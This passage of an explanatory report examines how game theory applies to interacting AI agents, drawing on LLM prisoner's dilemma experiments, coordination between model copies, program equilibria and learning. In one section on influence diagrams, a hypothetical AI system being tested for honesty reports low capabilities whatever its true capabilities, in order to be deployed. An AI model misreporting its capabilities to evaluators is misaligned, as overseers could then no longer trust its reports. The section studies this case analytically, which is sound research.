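These trends don't hold across all of a company's models. Among OpenAI's larger models, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. At Google, the rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso's steepest reported decline is 33-fold, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Each was the smallest model of its generation, but Nano models are a smaller class than Minis, and the rate was already down to 15.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 Nano.

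Different opponents also complicate comparisons between small and large models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time, about 30 points less than the larger Claude models. But its opponents had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6, which met only scripts. If Haiku had responded to each kind of move as it did but met Opus's mixture of moves, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after the first round instead of 37, against 68 per cent for Opus. That would remove nearly half the gap. (Some of the defections it met were retaliation for its own, so this calculation is rough.)

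### Playing against a copy

Two instances of the same model are likely to reason alike, and researchers can tell each that its partner is a copy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in games played once, without communication. They scored each pair on a scale where −1 is the worst possible joint result, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, and +1 is the best possible joint result.

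Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of them, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and a game in which the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. The other 11 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, had more mixed results. When the players had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B and several others scored below −0.5, which is worse than they would have done by tossing coins. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two players, which are copies of the same model and reason their way to the same action.

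A model can score highly without reasoning that it faces a copy of itself. In a stag hunt, where a risky action gives the highest payoff if both players choose it, a pair gets the full score if each player picks the action with the highest possible payoff. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that it faced a copy, so their results do not show how much this information affected the scores.

The prisoner's dilemma is more informative because defecting still yields a higher reward if a player takes the copy's move as given. These players were told to maximise their own reward, so each has a reason to cooperate only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. Some philosophers and game theorists call this reasoning superrationality. It departs from the usual assumption that a player's beliefs about the opponent stay the same whichever action the player considers.

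Shared identity helped less in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tried teams of two or three agents, using only the smaller models because of the cost. Some models still did better than the equilibrium in several games with two actions, but with three actions almost every score fell to about zero or below.

### Signals without an agreed meaning

Telling a model that its partner is a copy can also make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies partners who have never agreed on a convention. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can give up 5 to let Bob see the animal, or switch a light on or off for free. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also stop for a small reward, 1 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.

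If Alice pays, the pair is sure of 5. If she uses the light and Bob interprets it her way with probability q, they expect

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

assuming that he guesses. The light is therefore better only if q is above 3/4. Alice's problem resembles Row's in the electronic mail game.

Many models used the light without that confidence. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean the dog, and each described its own convention as natural. Most agents did worse together than they would have if Alice had paid. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose to pay as Alice and, as Bob, to stop when they saw a light.

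Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 now paid only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also paid less often.

A copy makes a good partner here only if the model is consistent. Suppose each instance independently adopts the model's more common convention with probability r and the opposite one otherwise. Two copies then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which exceeds 3/4 only when r is above about 85 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro met this standard and coordinated well with itself. If the model is less consistent, Alice and Bob may have common knowledge that they are the same program, but Alice cannot infer from this how Bob will interpret the light.

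Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Grok 4.5 more likely to pay. But GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2, so improvements in general ability have not reliably solved the problem. Adding a shared written statement of coordination principles to the prompts helped, and the agents consistently took the safe option and got 5.

The difference from Sinishaw and colleagues' findings makes sense given the payoffs. In a stag hunt, the payoffs single out one action, so two capable players can find it separately. But the two meanings of the light are equally good, so the players coordinate only if they happen to favour the same one.

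### Options that stand out

People often solve such problems by choosing something that stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. Participants picked any option, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to match a partner.

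The main comparison used versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. When told only to pick an option, the models matched one another more often than people did. Neither group was trying to coordinate, so the models' advantage came from having less varied preferences. The advantage narrowed when both groups were told to match. The models then did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on shared culture.

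Longer reasoning did not help gpt-oss-120B coordinate. Its explanations became more elaborate but often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option on the list, even though Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options. A prompt asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans worked better and brought the models to or above the human level.

Aharon and colleagues also paired gpt-oss models with human choices in a bargaining game. The choices came from a study published in 2020, so the results are not evidence of how people behave when they know their partner is a language model.

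### Putting the electronic mail game to a language model

Affonso's 38 games do not include the electronic mail game or a global game. The closest is a stag hunt in which each player gets 4 if both take the risk and 2 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Taking the risk is worthwhile if the other player does so with probability at least 2/3, the same confidence that B required. But the payoffs are known, so the game cannot test what happens when players' knowledge of each other's knowledge stops at some level. Affonso's coordination score counts any matching choices, even when both players play safe.

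In a direct test, an experimenter would describe the messages and payoffs to a model, tell it how many messages its computer has sent, and ask it to choose A or B. The experimenter could repeat the question for many message counts, then compare the answers with those from a version with one message and no confirmations. With the original penalty of 2 and a failure rate of 0.1, the main theories predict different choices for Row.

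| If Row | Endless confirmations, 50 messages sent | One message, no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| follows Rubinstein's induction | A | B, if Row expects Column to act on the message |
| goes by the order of mutual knowledge | B | A |
| reasons a few steps and expects level-0 players to choose B | B | B |
| always plays safe | A | A |

Asking a player to choose after different numbers of messages would help to identify limited reasoning, because a level-k player should switch to B at a number that depends on its level. The experimenter could also reduce the penalty to 0.5. B then becomes an equilibrium choice even with endless confirmations, so a player that chose A because of the induction might switch to B.

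A model may have read about Rubinstein's game in training, so the experimenter should use an unfamiliar story. Wording can also change a model's choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that rewriting the prompt for a bluffing game raised GPT-4o Mini's bluffing rate from 8 to about 65 per cent, but left Claude Haiku's almost unchanged. In the game with the light, Hayler and colleagues changed several models' choices just by making the signal red or blue instead of on or off. The experimenter would need to test several versions of the story before concluding anything about the model's reasoning, and to read the raw replies. If the software recorded A whenever a reply was empty, a model that never answered would look as if it had followed the induction perfectly.

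## What can be predicted about interacting AI agents

Two AI agents will defect against each other in a single prisoner's dilemma (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 if only one defects) if each maximises its own payoff and takes the other's move as given. To predict that they will defect in every round of a 10,000-round game, we must also assume that they know when the game ends and have mutual knowledge of each other's rationality thousands of levels deep.

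A forecaster can test such a prediction by identifying its assumptions, working out which departures from them are realistic, and checking whether it still holds under those departures.

| Claim | What it assumes | A realistic departure | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect in a single round | each takes the other's move as given | doubt about the other's rationality | yes |
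| Both defect in a single round | the same | agents who treat their own choice as evidence of a copy's choice | not necessarily |
| Both defect in every round of a long game | deeply nested knowledge of rationality and of the ending | a small chance that one cooperates until betrayed | not necessarily |
| Both choose B in the electronic mail game | each is at least 2/3 confident that the other will | endless automatic confirmations | no |

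In a repeated game, the forecaster should also compare the number of rounds with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the prior probability of a committed type.

### Ten thousand rounds and a one-in-a-million doubt

Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma for 10,000 rounds. Column thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Row is committed to cooperating until Column defects and then defecting forever. Otherwise Row is rational, and the rest of the game is common knowledge.

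In one equilibrium, rational players defect throughout. Column could cooperate in the first round to find out whether Row is committed, but she would give up 1 unit of payoff for an expected gain of only about 0.02. Row has no reason to cooperate either, because Column's first defection ends any chance of cooperation.

In another equilibrium, both players cooperate until 26 rounds are left. A rational Row then sometimes defects at random, so each time he cooperates, Column thinks it more likely that he is committed. The probability Column assigns to this roughly triples with every two rounds of cooperation. The end-game lasts 26 rounds because 13 triplings are enough to raise that probability from one in a million to certainty. Column also randomises, at a rate that keeps Row willing to continue.

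| Chance that Row is committed | Final rounds that may include defection in the cooperative equilibrium | Longest game in which defecting throughout is also an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 50 rounds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 500 rounds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26 | 500,000 rounds |

The middle column grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the last column grows with 1/ε. Cooperation is possible once a game is long compared with the logarithm, but the game must be far longer to rule out constant defection. A game of ten thousand rounds falls between 26 and 500,000, so the theory allows either almost complete cooperation or none.

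The prediction depends on the game and on the type of committed agent that might be present. If one agent instead faces a new challenger in each round, with the chain-store payoffs used earlier, a one-in-a-million chance that this agent always fights is enough to keep out the first 9,981 challengers. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the committed type always defects, the backward-induction prediction still holds.

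### Copies, versions and receipts

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that people seldom face opponents very similar to themselves, whereas having several copies of one program is quite normal. Copies may reason alike, but this helps them cooperate in a single round only if they take this similarity into account.

Suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's, and thinks the probability that its partner cooperates is higher by r if it cooperates too. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 but adds 3r to what it expects to receive from its partner's choice, so it cooperates if r is above 1/3. If a quarter of its possible partners are copies that always choose as it does, and the rest choose independently, r is 1/4 and the agent defects, even when its partner happens to be a copy. It would have cooperated if its operator had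 told it that its partner was a copy. A forecaster therefore needs to know what each agent has been told, as well as which model it runs on.

Agents running different versions of a model form a mixed population of types. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of its last-round trials and Gemini 3 Pro in none. An agent that might face either has far more than a one-in-a-million doubt about its opponent's type. If only 1 per cent of agents cooperate until betrayed, defecting throughout stops being an equilibrium in games of more than 50 rounds. Disclosing the version removes this doubt, which can end cooperation as easily as support it. Column has less reason to cooperate if she learns that Row is certain to maximise his own payoff and that he knows she knows this.

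Automatic receipts can recreate the electronic mail game between software agents. Limiting the number of confirmations or hiding the exact count from the agents prevents the worst of the coordination failure. For example, each agent might see only whether its computer has sent at least five messages, and choose B if it has. If one message in a hundred is lost, Row is 99 per cent sure, when its own computer has sent five, that Column's has too. This is an equilibrium, and both agents choose B in 91 per cent of plays of GB. But if Row can look up the count and finds exactly five messages and no reply, the fifth is slightly more likely than not to have been lost. Row then does better by choosing A, and the induction starts again.

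### Agents that read each other's code

Software can also be more transparent than people. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting something else. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding even a comment to one copy would make the original defect against it. Independent programmers are unlikely to write identical code.

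One could instead write a program that simulates its opponent and copies its move. But if both players do this, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and does whatever the opponent does.

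Suppose two copies of the program play each other with ε = 0.01. Each starts a chain of simulations that ends when one run cooperates outright, which takes 100 runs on average. The run that started that simulation then cooperates too, as does the one before it, and so on back to the original. The two copies therefore cooperate with probability 1 for any positive ε, but at ε = 0 the chain never ends and neither copy chooses an action.

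As in a contagion argument, a rare forced action determines all the others. If the programs defected outright with probability ε instead of cooperating, two copies would always defect. The designer adds this small departure deliberately, and it makes the outcome determinate.

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability q against the FairBot. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the other player expects

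1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, this is highest when q is 1. With ε at 0.01, a program that always cooperates gets 3 and one that always defects gets 1.03.

With a time limit, it again matters which quantity goes to its extreme first. Filan describes a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. Suppose a computer stops each chain after 1,000 runs. With ε at 0.01, the limit interrupts about four chains in 100,000, but with ε at one in a million, it interrupts 99.9 per cent of them. A designer therefore needs an ε that is small compared with the payoffs but large compared with 1 divided by the number of runs allowed.

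With more than two players, the simulations may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that when three programs each simulate both of the others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If each program starts both simulations with probability 1 − ε and otherwise starts neither, the process ends only about 1 per cent of the time when ε is 0.01. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some numbers removed from the start, so it has fewer layers left to run. The programs then halt with probability 1, even if they use different positive values of ε.

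Other programs cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that one such program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with an ε-grounded FairBot. Simulation may be more practical than proof for AI agents, since Cooper and colleagues note that it can be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do.

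Even if programs can read each other's code, that does not determine which programs people will submit. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes another equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, with payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. He also says that "robust" has no formal definition here, unlike in Kajii and Morris's test. Some operators will not publish their code. Trading firms, for example, have good reason to hide how their programs work.

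### Agents that disagree about the game

An AI agent may also be wrong about which game it is playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models this with influence diagrams, which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs. In the paper's version, each agent can have its own diagram of the game and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

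In their example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The human can see the system's true capabilities and is testing its honesty. But the system thinks the human sees only its report and wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. It also thinks all this is common knowledge.

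Foxabbott and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is a poor guide when beliefs conflict like this. It requires the human to respond well in the game she thinks she is playing, but lets her act at random in the game the system thinks they are playing. The system would then expect irrational behaviour from someone it supposedly believes to be rational.

They propose starting from a fixed assumption at the deepest level of belief and working outwards. Suppose the system believes that the human expects honest reports. It then expects her to deploy it if it reports low capabilities, so it always reports them. She foresees this, checks the true capabilities and deploys the system only when they are low. This happens 90 per cent of the time, although the system expected to be deployed every time.

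This method gives a definite prediction, but the prediction depends on the starting assumption, as in level-k models. If the system believed that the human expected it to report the opposite of the truth, it would always report high capabilities, and she would deploy it only 10 per cent of the time. That belief would be odd, but the example shows why a forecaster needs evidence about what the system thinks its evaluators expect. The system's error is also not a small departure from common knowledge, because the system is certain that it is playing a different game from the actual one.

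### Learning to play an equilibrium

Agents that start with different beliefs might still learn to predict each other. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) argues that reasoning agents will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium without special training. In Kang's model, an agent updates its beliefs about its opponent's strategy, draws one strategy at random from those beliefs and plays a best reply to it.

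An agent gets a lower payoff by drawing a strategy at random than by weighing all the possibilities. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two separate draws would differ. This limit is 0.18 for an agent that gives one strategy a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, and about 0.02 if the probabilities are 99 and 1 per cent. Kang proves that the loss disappears as the agent learns, and that play then comes arbitrarily close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game.

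The result has several conditions:

- the game repeats forever, and everyone sees every action;
- the one-round game is outside a class in which learning and good play can conflict;
- each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes its opponent's real one;
- the moves the agents see eventually reveal any difference between those strategies that would change the best reply.

Kang also covers agents who don't know their payoffs in advance, but the other conditions are hard to meet. For instance, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same until someone defects, but the best replies to them differ. An opponent running a new model version might also follow a strategy that isn't on the list.

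Kang reports that simulations with a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, confirmed the theory's predictions. In the simulations of the full method, the model chose its opponent's strategy from a supplied list, and the procedure then tested replies and selected the best one. The results are therefore better evidence of how the model acts within that procedure than of how it would act without it.

Even if every condition holds, the result is little help in predicting whether agents will cooperate, because the folk theorem allows patient players almost any level of cooperation in equilibrium. Kang also proves that agents who predict only the next move approach an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. The proof doesn't bound how long convergence takes, so a forecaster cannot use it to determine whether 10,000 rounds are enough. It also doesn't apply to a game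 that the agents know will end after 10,000 rounds.

### Whether common knowledge is worth assuming

A more general argument against relying on common knowledge is that real agents often coordinate without it. They always have at least a slight doubt about whether everyone heard an announcement, which rules common knowledge out. Yet one general can, for example, write "I will attack at noon" and then attack, and the receiver learns from the message which equilibrium to play.

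On this view, the electronic mail game discredits the theory's idea of rationality. Friends arrange dinner on messaging services that show when a message has been read, and it would be strange to call them irrational. Common knowledge can also be harmful. Suppose two people each name an amount from $0 to $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets an extra $10 unless they tie. Someone who expects the other to name $50 can name $49 and get $59. But if both follow this reasoning to its end, they name $0 and get nothing. Forecasters might do better to study how agents have behaved in the past, or to assume only common p-belief.

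One reply is that the original two generals problem asks for *guaranteed* coordination, and making failure rare does not guarantee it. Another is that uncertainty about others causes real failures. If two friends each say "I'll go if you go", neither has committed to going, and a group exchanging slow text messages may never settle whether to go.

The case is also weaker than it looks for the electronic mail game, where an independent doubt about rationality stops the induction only if it is large, at least 37 per cent when one message in ten fails. Agents who know each other moderately well would still fail to coordinate.

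Idealised theory cannot predict whether AI agents will cooperate in the 10,000-round prisoner's dilemma, and some would conclude that it is useless for AI. Others would argue that its fragile predictions show which assumptions to measure. Measuring them works well when it takes a lot of doubt to break the prediction. If a tester samples 20 agents at random and none of them always chooses B, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of the population do. If the agents know this too, the remaining doubt is too small to stop the induction.

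Measurement is much harder when even a tiny doubt can change how agents play. To be equally confident that fewer than one agent in a million is committed, a tester would need about three million trials without finding one. The tester would also have to know what the agents believe, because Column responds to her own estimate of the risk. In a chain-store game with 10,000 challengers, no test could show that the prior is small enough to justify backward induction, so a forecaster should abandon the backward-induction prediction.

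A designer can also change the interaction so that it no longer depends on the doubtful assumption. If the agents send one message without a receipt, the designer does not need to know how deeply they reason about confirmations. If each side can run the other agent's published code, it can check directly what that agent does instead of relying on some guesses about its rationality, provided the operator actually uses the published program.
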